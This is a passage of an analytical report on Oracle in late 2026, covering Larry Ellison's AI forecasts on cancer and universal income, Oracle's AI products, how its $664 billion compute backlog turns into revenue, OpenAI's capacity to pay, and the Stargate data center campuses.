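# Oracle's AI infrastructure and health-records businesses when Larry Ellison predicted abundance in October 2026

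## What Ellison predicted in October 2026 and what Oracle sells

Oracle is an American technology company that sells database software, business applications, cloud computing and hospital record systems. In October 2026 its co-founder Larry Ellison told the company's annual customer conference that AI would eliminate most cancers within ten years, and that taxes on robots' work could fund a high income for everyone. Oracle was then borrowing heavily to build data centers for AI developers, especially OpenAI, and was bringing a new health-records system to market. Ellison therefore had a financial interest in AI, and in medical AI in particular. How much that interest should count against his forecasts depends on exactly what he predicted and how Oracle makes money.

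### The conversation with Seema Verma

The conference, Oracle AI World, ran in Las Vegas from 25 to 28 October, according to *日本オラクル三澤社長が「Oracle AI World」「Suite World」を総括* on the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch (Cloud Watch, 2026). On Tuesday the 27th, Ellison held a session on AI in healthcare with Seema Verma, who runs Oracle's health and life sciences division and previously headed the US agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs.

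The fullest account of Ellison's forecasts is *החזון של אורקל* ("Oracle's vision") by Or-El (אור-אל, 2026), a reporter for the Israeli outlet ynet. Or-El quotes Ellison in Hebrew, so his English wording is certain only where an English-language reporter also printed it.

Cancer is the only subject on which Ellison set a date. Or-El (אור-אל, 2026), in *רוב סוגי הסרטן ייעלמו בתוך 10 שנים* ("Most types of cancer will disappear within 10 years"), reports him saying that most types of cancer will be gone within five years, and certainly within ten, and calling this the greatest gift AI will give the world. Nagraj (2026), in *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier*, gives the range as "five to 10 years". The Hebrew version differs slightly in that Ellison expects five years and treats ten as the outer limit, which puts the dates at October 2031 and October 2036. He added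 that treatment would reach the whole world and would not be a privilege of rich people in New York or California.

Even if "most types" of cancer were gone, most cancer deaths could remain, because a few common types account for a large share of patients. Ellison also did not specify whether "gone" means that people would stop getting the disease or that doctors would cure it, though his talk of treatments suggests a cure. Or-El cautions that the forecast is Ellison's own and not an agreed medical assessment.

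Ellison said the cure would come through drug discovery, diagnosis, wider access to care and clinical trials, in which patients test new treatments. He spent some time on trials, arguing that they draw on too narrow a range of people because most take place in large research hospitals in major cities. He said a system Oracle sells, which also connects to hospitals using competitors' software, would let patients join from anywhere, and he described a trial network in Africa in which Oracle takes part.

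He was also optimistic about robotic surgery. He said a robot that can see a tumor at the level of single cells could cut out the cancerous cells with very little harm to the healthy tissue around them. With practice, such robots would go from good to nearly perfect, and they would cost less. He had made a similar argument at the 2025 conference, where The National (2025) quoted him as saying that "robots will be much better surgeons than human beings can be". Constellation Research's *Oracle CTO Larry Ellison on AI use cases* also describes his idea of machines with better vision and coordination than a surgeon's. On cancer itself, The National's 2025 report has only the claim that AI could hasten early detection, which is much milder than his prediction a year later that cancer would disappear in a decade.

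When Verma asked why medicine mattered so much to him, Ellison said that his mother had died of cancer during his first year at the University of Illinois, and he called her death one of the hardest experiences of his life. His family had decided that he would become a doctor, and he had read a good deal about medicine. He knew that his mother was in the hospital, but he was in denial about how ill she was.

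### Robots, taxes and cheap houses

Ellison also expects robots to take over more and more of the work that people do now. Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages, so they would have to change what they tax as machines replaced workers. Ellison proposes taxing the economic value that the robots produce and paying the proceeds out to the whole population. He calls the result a "universal high income", a phrase that Hale (2026), in *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich*, also reports. The better-known universal basic income, by contrast, is meant to cover only a minimum. Or-El reports no tax rate, payment size or date, beyond Ellison's belief that it will come within our lifetimes.

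Ellison used a house to illustrate how the cost of things could fall. In his example, labor makes up 80% of the cost of a house and robots do all of that labor, so the cost could drop by 80%. A house that costs $500,000 to build, with $400,000 going to labor and $100,000 to materials, would then cost $100,000. But he assumed both the labor share and the complete replacement of workers for the example, and the full 80% drop requires robot labor to cost nothing. If it cost a quarter as much as human labor, the house would cost $200,000, a saving of 60%. The calculation also leaves out the price of the land. The 80% is better read as a ceiling under generous conditions than as a forecast of house prices.

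In summary, Ellison said AI would make everyone richer, healthier and, he hoped, smarter. Only his cancer forecast is specific enough to judge right or wrong in 2036 without much argument.

### The sales pitch around the forecasts

Much of the conversation was about products, and the most detailed English account of that part is *Larry Ellison Says Oracle Health Modules Plug Into Epic* (Smith, 2026). Ellison began with a fear then common among software investors, that AI would let companies write their own programs and put business software vendors out of business. "I don't think that's quite true," he said. In his view, commercial software has never covered everything that a hospital or a bank needs, so customers buy a suite, build extensions to it and connect other tools. He argued that AI lets vendors supply what is missing, one industry at a time, starting with healthcare because it is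 the hardest.

He told a story about his son's broken leg. Neither the orthopedic surgeon at Stanford nor the radiologist could bring up the X-rays, and a systems specialist had to find them. With Oracle's software, a doctor would ask for the images in plain English. A doctor could also tell the system to raise a patient's dose of a heart drug from 25 to 50 milligrams, and the system would read the order back and enter it in the notes.

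Bruce (2026) also reported, in *Larry Ellison's AI pitch to Epic hospitals*, that Oracle was targeting hospitals that already run the records system of Epic, its main competitor. Ellison said such a hospital could switch on Oracle's cancer module without moving any data, because the module would read the patient's record through the hospital's existing connections. "Maybe ours is better. Maybe ours isn't," he said, and left the hospitals to judge. A patient portal would reach its first users in November. These promises are more modest and nearer-term than the forecasts, and hospitals can check them.

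### Altman's warning

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared at the conference on the same day, as a guest in a keynote by Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives. Or-El contrasts Ellison, who promises utopia, with Altman, who warns that the road there is full of dangers. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman urges companies to focus on AI security threat*, Nagraj (2026) reports that the warning was about security and that Altman told companies they needed to protect themselves against the threats AI poses. That warning is narrower than Or-El's contrast suggests, and someone could fully accept it and still expect everything Ellison described.

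Most of what Altman is reported to have said is in line with Ellison's forecasts. *OpenAI, Oracle, hand AI keys to the business* (Goldstuck, 2026) quotes him on how AI was helping to discover new science. Altman said that OpenAI's models could not do grade-school mathematics four years earlier and were now solving some of the hardest open problems in the field. He said the last six months had felt even faster. The mathematical results are real and relevant to how seriously to take bold forecasts about AI. They are less directly relevant to cancer, where a new idea still has to be shown to work in patients, which takes years. Altman also had an interest of his own, since OpenAI was Oracle's partner in several of the products Oracle launched that day, including a security tool.

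### What Oracle sells

Ellison co-founded Oracle, which is now based in Texas, in 1977. Its original product is the database, a program that stores an organization's records, such as a bank's accounts or an airline's bookings, and retrieves them quickly and reliably. On top of the database, Oracle sells Fusion, a set of applications that large organizations use to run their accounts, staff and supply chains, and NetSuite, which does similar work for smaller firms. Its cloud division, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, rents out computing. Most of the health business came from Oracle's 2022 purchase of Cerner, a maker of hospital record systems.

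Ellison does not run the company day to day. Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia became joint chief executives in 2025, when Safra Catz left that job to become vice chair. Kang (강, 2026), in *오라클, '일하는 AI'로 기업 혁신*, reports that Sicilia used his own keynote, on 26 October, to present a plan for AI that carries out business tasks instead of only supplying information and helping staff. His comments on work were milder than Ellison's. Hale (2026), in *Oracle co-CEO Mike Sicilia questions whether all of today's work will be* 'necessary', quotes him as saying that AI will "give people more time to be human".

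### Chips, megawatts and rented computing

Renting computing to AI developers is a different business from selling software, and it depends on a chip called the GPU (graphics processing unit), which does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images for video games, but they also suit AI, because training and running a model both consist largely of multiplying huge tables of numbers. One GPU is far too slow for a leading model, so developers link tens of thousands or more, in one building or several neighboring ones, to work on the same job.

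Companies usually give the size of such a site in units of electrical power, because power limits how many chips can run there and remains a useful measure when the owner replaces the chips. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. If each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, uses about two kilowatts, a megawatt runs roughly 500 chips and a gigawatt roughly half a million. In 2025 Ellison compared a 1.2-gigawatt AI complex to a million American homes. The blogger zionzhao (2025), in *AI Changes Everything*, found the comparison plausible because an average US household draws between 1 and 1.5 kilowatts.

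Very few AI developers own enough of these buildings, so most rent from a provider. The provider usually pays for the site, power connection, cooling and chips, and keeps everything running. The customer sends in its programs and data over a network and pays to use the machines. An ordinary business might rent a few servers for an afternoon, but an AI developer wants a large block of chips for years, so it signs an AI compute contract that commits it to paying Oracle for their use over that period.

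Once Oracle has written a database program, producing another copy costs almost nothing. But to serve another computing customer, Oracle needs another building full of chips, and it normally has to find much of the money before it starts collecting rent.

### What Oracle announced

Oracle launched products for both trades in Las Vegas. Four of the software products came out of the partnership with OpenAI, and the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026) explains how they work. Oracle AI Workspace connects ChatGPT to Oracle's business applications so that the chatbot can carry out tasks in them for an employee. In Oracle's example, a late supplier has put a customer's order at risk, and someone has to look for a substitute product, check the stock, confirm the shipping, work out the cost and change the order. Workspace is meant to keep track of the goal as it moves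 between the applications needed for these steps.

App Composer lets employees with no technical training build small programs with an AI assistant. It scans each program for security holes and then runs it on Oracle's cloud. AI Security Mesh uses an OpenAI model tuned for security work to find weak points in a customer's software, rank them by severity and suggest repairs. Oracle also offers small businesses a free starter bundle with $12,000 a year in cloud credit.

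Oracle had some evidence that customers were taking up its AI tools. Cormac Watters, who heads the applications business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Or-El that about 80% of Fusion customers were using them, up from about 25% a year before. The figure is Oracle's own, and it counts any customer who uses the tools at all, so it doesn't show how much they use them or what they pay. Magouyrk said in his keynote that AI now writes more than 70% of Oracle's software.

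Oracle's main computing news was its announcement with Google on 27 October that it would offer Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) in its cloud (Oracle, 2026). Google designed these chips specifically for AI, as an alternative to GPUs, and no other large cloud company had offered them before. Inside Oracle's data centers, the TPUs will exchange data partly through Google's optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer beams of light to the right machine. This saves power because the light doesn't have to be turned into an electrical signal and back again on the way.

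Oracle also plans to install chips from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a silicon wafer, and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which runs trained models. OpenAI rents Oracle's data centers as well, and its models power Oracle's new software.

None of the Google hardware was in place when Ellison spoke. The first TPUs are due in 2027, with more to follow over several years. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) notes that the companies had not disclosed the capacity, the prices or which chip models Oracle would get.

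## How AI compute contracts become revenue

Oracle can't count any revenue from an AI compute contract until the customer has accepted working chips, which can be a year or more after signing. At the end of August 2026, Oracle had $664 billion in signed contracts that it had not yet delivered, nearly ten times its revenue for the previous financial year. OpenAI probably accounts for a little under half of that sum, so a lot of what Oracle hopes to earn from AI depends on whether OpenAI can pay.

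### One contract from start to finish

Suppose a developer agrees to rent a block of chips for five years at $100 million a month, or $6 billion in all. The numbers are invented, but the accounting follows Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator. On the day of signing, Oracle adds $6 billion to its remaining performance obligations (RPO), which investors also call the backlog, but its revenue doesn't change. RPO is the value of contracted services that Oracle has not yet delivered and so has not counted as revenue.

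RPO covers all of Oracle's contracts, including those for software. It consists of money customers have paid in advance, invoices they have not yet paid, and amounts Oracle will bill later. It mostly excludes charges that depend on how much a customer uses. It also doesn't include costs, so $6 billion of RPO could be very profitable or not profitable at all.

Oracle then has to get the chips running. Suppose half are ready 12 months after signing and the other half after 18 months. The customer tests each batch and confirms that it works, which is called acceptance. Acceptance now takes 24 hours at Oracle's main site for OpenAI, in Abilene, Texas, according to *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026). Oracle starts to count revenue when it makes the service available. It spreads revenue from a fixed subscription evenly over the term, but if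 the customer pays by use, it counts revenue as the customer uses the machines. It bills cloud customers monthly, quarterly or annually, and usually expects payment within 30 days.

In the example, Oracle earns nothing in the first year, $50 million a month from month 12 and $100 million a month from month 18. Three years after signing, it has earned $2.1 billion, or 35% of the contract. When each batch's five years end, the customer can renew or leave.

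If the second batch is six months late, $300 million of revenue moves out of the first three years. Oracle still gets the money eventually, but in the meantime it may be paying for a building that earns nothing, and under some contracts it also owes penalties for the delay. The customer might also run out of money halfway through the contract, or pay every bill and then leave. Oracle leases much of its data center space from other companies, and it warns that the length and price of those leases typically don't match its customers' contracts. If a lease runs for 15 years and the customer leaves after five, Oracle owes another ten years of rent whether or not it finds a new customer. Electricity poses a similar but smaller risk, because Oracle has fixed the price for some customers while its power suppliers can raise theirs.

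Oracle's managers play down the risk of delay. When analysts asked in September 2026 about reported holdups at sites in Wisconsin and New Mexico, Clay Magouyrk, the joint chief executive who runs the cloud business, answered that large sites open in stages over many quarters, so one late site has little effect on any single quarter. Kovar quotes him calling a plan that needs every delivery to arrive on time a "bad plan." That is a fair answer if one or two sites slip by a few months, but staged openings would not help much if, for example, a shortage of chips or power held up many sites at once.

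### The quarter to 31 August 2026

Oracle (2026) reported that revenue rose 30% from a year earlier to $19.3 billion in the quarter to 31 August, the first of fiscal 2027. Revenue from cloud infrastructure, the division that rents out computing, rose 121% to $7.4 billion. Revenue from business applications in the cloud grew 10% to $4.2 billion, and revenue from traditional software fell 3% to $5.5 billion as customers moved to the cloud.

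In the same quarter of 2025, cloud infrastructure brought in $3.3 billion of Oracle's $14.9 billion total, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Oracle Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The division therefore produced roughly nine-tenths of Oracle's growth over the year. Some of that growth came from databases and ordinary computing, which cloud infrastructure also includes, but AI customers took most of the new capacity Oracle discussed. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts and more than 300,000 GPUs in the 2026 quarter. Magouyrk said this was almost three times the previous quarter's total and 73% of what Oracle delivered in all of fiscal 2026, which implies about 1,160 megawatts for that year.

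Profit grew much more slowly than computing revenue. Oracle's adjusted operating profit, which leaves out some costs such as stock-based pay, rose 31% to $8.2 billion. Finance chief Hilary Maxson said on the earnings call that the data center expansion had lowered gross margin, according to a Chinese transcript, *甲骨文电话会* ("Oracle earnings call") (Long [龙玥], 2026). Savings elsewhere kept the adjusted operating margin at about 42%.

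Oracle expects revenue of at least $90 billion in fiscal 2027, about a third more than the $67.4 billion of fiscal 2026. Oracle (2026) had already given the $90 billion figure in June, so only the words "at least" were new, though some coverage called this a raised forecast.

The forecast is still demanding. Oracle expects second-quarter revenue to grow 30–34% from $16.1 billion a year earlier, which comes to between $20.9 billion and $21.6 billion. To reach $90 billion, it would then need nearly $25 billion in each of the last two quarters. This is plausible because customers took over many of the 300,000 new GPUs partway through the summer, so those chips brought in revenue for only part of the first quarter and will do so for all of the later ones.

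### How the backlog reached $664 billion

RPO rose from about $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion three months later. Safra Catz, then the chief executive, said Oracle had signed "four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three different customers" in the quarter. She also predicted that RPO would pass $500 billion within months, which it did by the end of November.

| End of | RPO | Change in the quarter | What Oracle said about the new contracts |
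|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $455 billion | +$317 billion | Four very large contracts with three customers |
| November 2025 | $523 billion | +$68 billion | New commitments from Meta, NVIDIA and others |
| February 2026 | $553 billion | +$29 billion | Mostly large AI contracts |
| May 2026 | $638 billion | +$85 billion | Mostly large AI contracts |
| August 2026 | $664 billion | +$26 billion | More than $30 billion of AI contracts |

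(The February figures don't quite add up because of rounding.)

The backlog grew by $209 billion, or 46%, between August 2025 and August 2026. It had grown by about one and a half times that dollar amount in the three months before that, when three customers accounted for most of the new contract value. Those three months produced about 60% of all the growth between May 2025 and August 2026.

The 2026 contracts also differ from earlier ones in who pays for the chips. Oracle said in March that it did not expect to raise extra money for most of its new AI contracts because customers were either paying in advance or supplying their own hardware. It said much the same in June and September.

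RPO rises when Oracle signs or renews a contract and falls as it delivers, so it grew by only $26 billion in the latest quarter even though Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts. If nearly all of the quarter's $19.3 billion of revenue came out of RPO, Oracle must have signed or renewed about $45 billion of contracts of all kinds. RPO had risen by $85 billion in the spring, so the smaller rise might suggest that demand was cooling, but Oracle says demand is growing faster than it can supply. One quarter is too short a period to tell, because a single contract can be worth tens of billions of dollars.

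### When the backlog is due

Oracle publishes a rough timetable for turning RPO into revenue. In its annual report, it expected to recognize 12% of the May total as revenue within 12 months, 34% in the two years after that, another 34% in the next two, and the remaining 20% later. For the August total, Oracle's quarterly filing gives 13% within 12 months, according to Mark (2026) in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*, a post on an investment blog. On the earnings call, Maxson said about half of the August total would become revenue within 36 months.

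| Period | May 2026: share of $638 billion | In dollars | August 2026: share of $664 billion | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 12% | $77 billion | 13% | $86 billion |
| Months 13 to 36 | 34% | $217 billion | about 37% | about $246 billion |
| After month 36 | 54% | $345 billion | about 50% | about $332 billion |

"About half" is loose. If Maxson meant 48% rather than 52%, the three-year figure would be $27 billion lower.

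The $86 billion covers the 12 months to August 2027, not fiscal 2027. It excludes future sales and renewals, so it is not a forecast of total revenue. The next line of the table shows that contracts Oracle had already signed would bring in about $123 billion a year between September 2027 and August 2029, nearly twice the entire company's revenue in fiscal 2026.

A low first-year share is normal for this kind of business and is not a sign of trouble in itself. Mark's headline says "only 13%" of the backlog is due within a year, but the invented contract above produces no revenue in its first year and is healthy. Long waits also explain how 20% of the May backlog could fall more than five years away when Oracle's cloud contracts generally last one to five years. A five-year contract for a site that opens in 2028 runs until 2033. The newest contracts also involve long waits, and Maxson said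 they would bring in revenue only in fiscal 2028 or later. The slow timetable does mean that customers have yet to pay for most of what they have ordered.

So far Oracle has kept to its forecasts for cloud infrastructure. In September 2025 it expected the division's revenue to grow 77% in fiscal 2026 and to reach $144 billion a year by fiscal 2030, according to Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?*. Revenue did grow 77% in fiscal 2026, to $18.1 billion. To reach $144 billion, it would have to grow by about 68% a year for four more years. Growth in the latest quarter was well above that pace, but the pace gets harder to sustain as the division gets bigger. In the last of those years, the division would have to add about $58 billion in revenue.

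### The OpenAI contract

Most of the jump in the summer of 2025 came from OpenAI, whose contract with Oracle is reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, starting in 2027. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the partnership covered up to 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity. The full terms are not public.

The 4.5 gigawatts is nearly four times the capacity Oracle delivered to all its customers in fiscal 2026. At the record pace it set in the summer of 2026, Oracle would need more than five quarters to deliver that much, even if it delivered nothing to anyone else.

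The reported average of $60 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts works out to about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. Oracle's summer deliveries used roughly 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, somewhat more than the two kilowatts assumed earlier. At that rate, 4.5 gigawatts would run about 1.6 million GPUs, and OpenAI would pay around $4.30 an hour for each. At two kilowatts per GPU, the price would be nearer $3. These estimates are crude, partly because companies measure a site's power in different ways. They matter because OpenAI will compare what it pays with the market price for as long as the contract lasts.

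Oracle does not publish OpenAI's share of the backlog, so outsiders can only estimate it. When RPO was $523 billion, *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*, an article on the investing site Rallies, put the share at more than half. Dividing OpenAI's $300 billion deal by the August 2026 backlog gives 45%. The true share could be higher if OpenAI has signed more contracts since; interactive investor's *ii view* reports that the growth in the spring of 2026 "is thought to include OpenAI". It could be lower if Oracle can't count the full $300 billion as a firm commitment. A share of 40% to 50%, or $266 billion to $332 billion, seems reasonable.

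OpenAI is already a large user of Oracle's computing. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in the summer of 2026, which brought six of the site's eight buildings into service, and OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. But OpenAI has paid little so far compared with what it has promised. Oracle reports that no customer accounted for 10% or more of its revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI can't have provided more than about $6.7 billion. An average of $60 billion a year would be about nine times that.

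### Whether OpenAI can pay

The best available figure for OpenAI's revenue in October 2026 is about $50 billion a year, scaled up from a recent, shorter period. It comes from a blog post by Mark, who says investors had been passing around a figure of $70 billion and attributes the difference to accounting. A blog post is weak support for such an important number, so this comparison uses both figures. Oracle's average bill of $60 billion a year would be 120% of OpenAI's revenue on the lower figure and 86% on the higher one. In either case, OpenAI could not pay it from revenue at October's rate, since it also has to pay staff and other suppliers.

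But OpenAI doesn't have to pay $60 billion in October 2026. The contract starts in 2027, and the customer normally pays for capacity only once it is available, so the early bills should be much smaller. If OpenAI paid $20 billion in the first year, then $50 billion, $70 billion and finally $80 billion in each of the last two, the total would still be $300 billion. The first of those payments looks manageable for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The last two don't, unless it grows a great deal. (If each batch of chips has its own five-year term, the payments would spread over more than five years and the peak would be lower.)

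If OpenAI can afford to spend half its revenue on Oracle, it needs revenue of $120 billion a year to cover the average bill and $160 billion to cover an $80 billion peak. Its revenue would have to reach 2.4 to 3.2 times the October level by around 2030. Few companies of that size have ever grown so fast, although OpenAI's product has also improved unusually quickly. Half is a generous assumption, because Oracle isn't OpenAI's only large supplier. Mark cites a Wall Street Journal report that the chipmaker Broadcom was looking for more than $50 billion of financing for AI chips that it is developing with OpenAI.

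OpenAI can cover a shortfall for some time by raising money from investors, and may well have to. Oracle's revenue therefore depends on investors' confidence in OpenAI as well as on what OpenAI's customers pay. Both could easily fall at once, because investors are likely to lose confidence when OpenAI's growth slows, which is when it would need their money most. Simply Wall St's *Oracle’s OpenAI Concerns Put Massive AI Infrastructure Plans Under Scrutiny* discusses a report that OpenAI might struggle to fund future computing contracts, and what could happen to Oracle if OpenAI had to delay or renegotiate them.

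### The other customers

If OpenAI accounts for 45% of the backlog, other customers account for about $364 billion. That is more than five times Oracle's fiscal 2026 revenue, and part of it is ordinary software and database business. Oracle named Meta and NVIDIA as AI customers in its December 2025 results, and Simply Wall St adds xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Rallies article gives the number of AI customers as more than 700, but most of them must be small, because Oracle warns that a number of large customers dominate some of its cloud services.

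These customers carry different risks. Meta has a very profitable advertising business and could pay for its computing even if its AI products earned little. xAI is more like OpenAI in that it needs AI itself to be profitable. NVIDIA makes most of the GPUs that Oracle buys, so some of the money it pays Oracle comes back to it. This gives NVIDIA a reason to rent computing even if it doesn't need it, because the rent helps Oracle buy more chips. NVIDIA may still find the computing useful, but its contract is weaker evidence of demand than one from a company that sells nothing to Oracle.

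### What could shrink the backlog

Accounting rules let Oracle count only the part of a contract that the customer has committed to, so OpenAI presumably can't leave without paying. But a legal claim is worth little against a customer that has no money. Oracle acknowledges that some of its customers "may be highly leveraged" (deep in debt) and that its credit checks and advance payments can't remove the risk.

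OpenAI would probably not need to go bankrupt for Oracle to lose out. If OpenAI were short of cash, it could ask for a lower price or a later start, and Oracle might agree rather than go to court against its biggest customer while over a million GPUs stood idle. A price cut would reduce RPO immediately, whereas a delay would only lower the share due within 12 or 36 months, because OpenAI would still owe the same total. Between May and August 2026 both shares rose, from 12% to 13% and from 46% to about half, so there was no sign of a large delay by then. Some of that rise was automatic, because every contract was three months closer to delivery.

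The industry may also be counting the same demand twice. Oracle counts each of its contracts only once. But because computing has been scarce, a developer that fears running short may reserve more than it needs from several providers at once, and each provider adds its full contract to its backlog. The providers would then be building for customers who can't use, or can't afford, everything they have ordered. The Rallies article also reports a Goldman Sachs warning that data center occupancy would peak in late 2026, with a risk of too much capacity afterwards.

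### Oracle's evidence of demand

Oracle answers these doubts mainly with two numbers from the summer of 2026. Kovar quotes Magouyrk as saying that "GPU utilization remains extremely high at 97.9 percent in Q1" and that all the GPU capacity whose contracts expired in the quarter "was renewed or resold at a 20 percent premium to prior contracts."

The utilization figure is the weaker of the two. Magouyrk did not explain how Oracle calculates it. If a GPU counts as used whenever a customer is renting it, long contracts would keep the figure high even if customers leave the chips idle. Still, 97.9% utilization makes a glut in the summer of 2026 unlikely. It doesn't rule one out for 2028, when Oracle and its competitors expect to have far more chips running.

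The 20% premium is better evidence, because it comes from customers who were free to leave. The increase is also surprising, because new GPUs do much more work for the same electricity, which would normally make old ones cheaper to rent. According to Long, most of these GPUs had been in use for four years or more, an age at which many people would have expected them to be close to scrap.

Oracle assumes that its servers last six years and spreads their cost over that time, so a $30,000 GPU adds $5,000 a year to its expenses. If the GPU were worthless after four years, the true cost would be $7,500 a year, and Oracle would be overstating its profit. The renewals suggest that six years is a reasonable assumption, at least while computing capacity is scarce.

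"Renewed or resold" also means that some customers probably left and Oracle replaced them. This supports management's claim, reported in the Rallies article, that Oracle can move AI capacity from one client to another within hours. If a customer with 5,000 GPUs stopped paying in October 2026, Oracle would very likely find another who would pay the same price or more.

OpenAI's capacity would be much harder to re-lease. If Oracle had to find new customers for 4.5 gigawatts, it would be offering more than five times its record quarterly delivery at once, probably while other developers were also struggling. Even a 20% price cut would cost it $12 billion a year. The GPUs that earned the premium are also a small and unusual sample. Chips that were four years old in 2026 date from 2022 or earlier, before the AI boom, when Oracle's computing business was a fraction of its present size. Oracle has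 not said how many of them came up for renewal.

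## Building the data centers

Before OpenAI can pay Oracle for computing, other companies have to find land, put up buildings and bring in electricity. By late October 2026 they had nearly finished one giant campus for Oracle in Abilene, Texas, and were building four more of similar or larger size. None of the four was running yet. All five belong to Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

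### From bare land to working chips

A campus starts with a large site that can get power. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, Cloverleaf Infrastructure supplied the land and Vantage Data Centers took on the development, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Oracle announce Stargate data center site in Wisconsin*. The developer gets the permits, hires the builders and normally owns the finished buildings, which Oracle rents. In Wisconsin, Vantage owns and operates the campus and Oracle runs the servers, according to Baxtel, a directory of data centers.

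Oracle often signs a lease before the data center is built. Its New Mexico lease runs for 18 years, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects, while OpenAI's contract runs for about five.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips at the Abilene data center and OpenAI as their user. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, puts the cost of Abilene, chips included, at $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts of computing equipment, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. An empty building with its power supply typically costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Oracle's part of the work, supplying the chips, therefore usually costs more than the building, except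 under the newer contracts in which customers bring their own hardware.

The developer hands the building over to Oracle. Some months later, once the machines are installed and working, Oracle hands the computing capacity over to OpenAI. Oracle normally starts paying rent at the first handover, and OpenAI starts paying Oracle at the second. If the building is late, the developer bears much of the cost, because it has an unfinished building and collects no rent. If the delay comes after Oracle has taken the building, Oracle owes rent and may also own idle chips.

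Electricity is often the slowest part. A developer can ask the local utility for a grid connection or build a power plant on the site. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a connection has grown from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview. An on-site plant requires generating equipment, a gas supply and an air-pollution permit. Stargate's developers chose their own plants at three of Oracle's five campuses because they expected that to be faster, but it isn't clear that it has been. Amazon used grid power for a campus in Indiana that it built for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. That project started at around the same time as Abilene, but it passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much.

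### Abilene

Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, is building the Abilene campus, and Oracle has leased all eight buildings for OpenAI. The site covers 1,100 acres, and Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 construction workers there in September 2025.

Crews began clearing land around the end of May 2024, and the first building was fully running about 16 months later, according to Epoch AI. The second followed in December 2025. The six buildings Oracle had delivered by 10 September 2026 provide 618 megawatts (103 per building), or 75% of the planned capacity.

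The chip deliveries fit this account. Long reports that the summer's 131,000 GPUs were 1.9 times the previous quarter's number, so the previous quarter's was about 69,000 and the total for both was about 200,000. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Epoch AI's survey of the program's American sites, cites Crusoe as saying that each building holds 50,000, so 200,000 chips would fill four buildings. Oracle said in March that two were running and reported six in September, an increase of four.

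GPT-6 Astra was trained at Abilene. That is better evidence that the site works than a count of deliveries, because training a leading model requires very many chips to run together for a long time.

Cutting acceptance to 24 hours also brings in revenue sooner. At the $3 to $4.30 per GPU-hour estimated earlier for OpenAI's contract, a full building of 50,000 chips would bring in roughly $4 million to $5 million a day, so cutting a week from testing them all would bring forward about $30 million. That helps, but opening the building three months late would cost far more.

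According to Cleanview, Crusoe planned to finish the third and fourth buildings at Abilene in March 2026, but they were still not online in June. Cleanview also cites a report by the technology outlet The Information that trouble with power and cooling equipment took the site down for days at a time during the first winter.

The power plant contributed to both the speed and the cost. Crusoe applied in August 2024 to build a 360-megawatt gas plant, and Texas regulators approved it six days later. The most efficient kind of gas turbine had a waiting list of up to seven years, so Crusoe bought turbines derived from aircraft engines. Its chief executive has put the cost of its data centers, including gas plants, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, about twice the typical figure.

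In March 2026 OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the campus. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*, Oracle had wanted OpenAI to take six more buildings, but the extra power was at least a year away and OpenAI preferred to put Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* adds that Bloomberg and Reuters had also blamed long negotiations over financing. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" and said the existing campus was on track. Both accounts can be largely true, since the eight original buildings went ahead without the expansion. Microsoft later agreed to take 900 megawatts on the neighboring land, so Crusoe still had a customer.

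In September, Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimated that they would be running by 1 November, based on how long an earlier building took from a similar stage. That may be slightly early, because Oracle still described the campus as approaching completion later that month, according to Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE*.

### The four campuses still under construction

Developers state the size of a campus as either IT power, which is the electricity its computers use, or total power, which also includes cooling, lighting and other needs. Epoch AI finds that total power is usually 20–50% higher than IT power. Abilene's 824 megawatts of IT power correspond to about 1.2 gigawatts in total.

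| Campus | Developer | IT power | Total power | Power source | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 1,400 MW | 2.0 GW | On-site gas engines | November 2028 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Stack and BorderPlex | 1,750 MW | 2.2 GW | On-site fuel cells | End of 2028 |
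| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | about 1,000 MW | 1.3 GW | Grid | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 988 MW | 1.4 GW | Grid and batteries | End of 2028 |
| Total | | about 5,960 MW | 8.1 GW | | |

Most of these sizes and dates are Epoch AI's estimates, and the dates are much less certain than the sizes.

### Shackelford County, Texas

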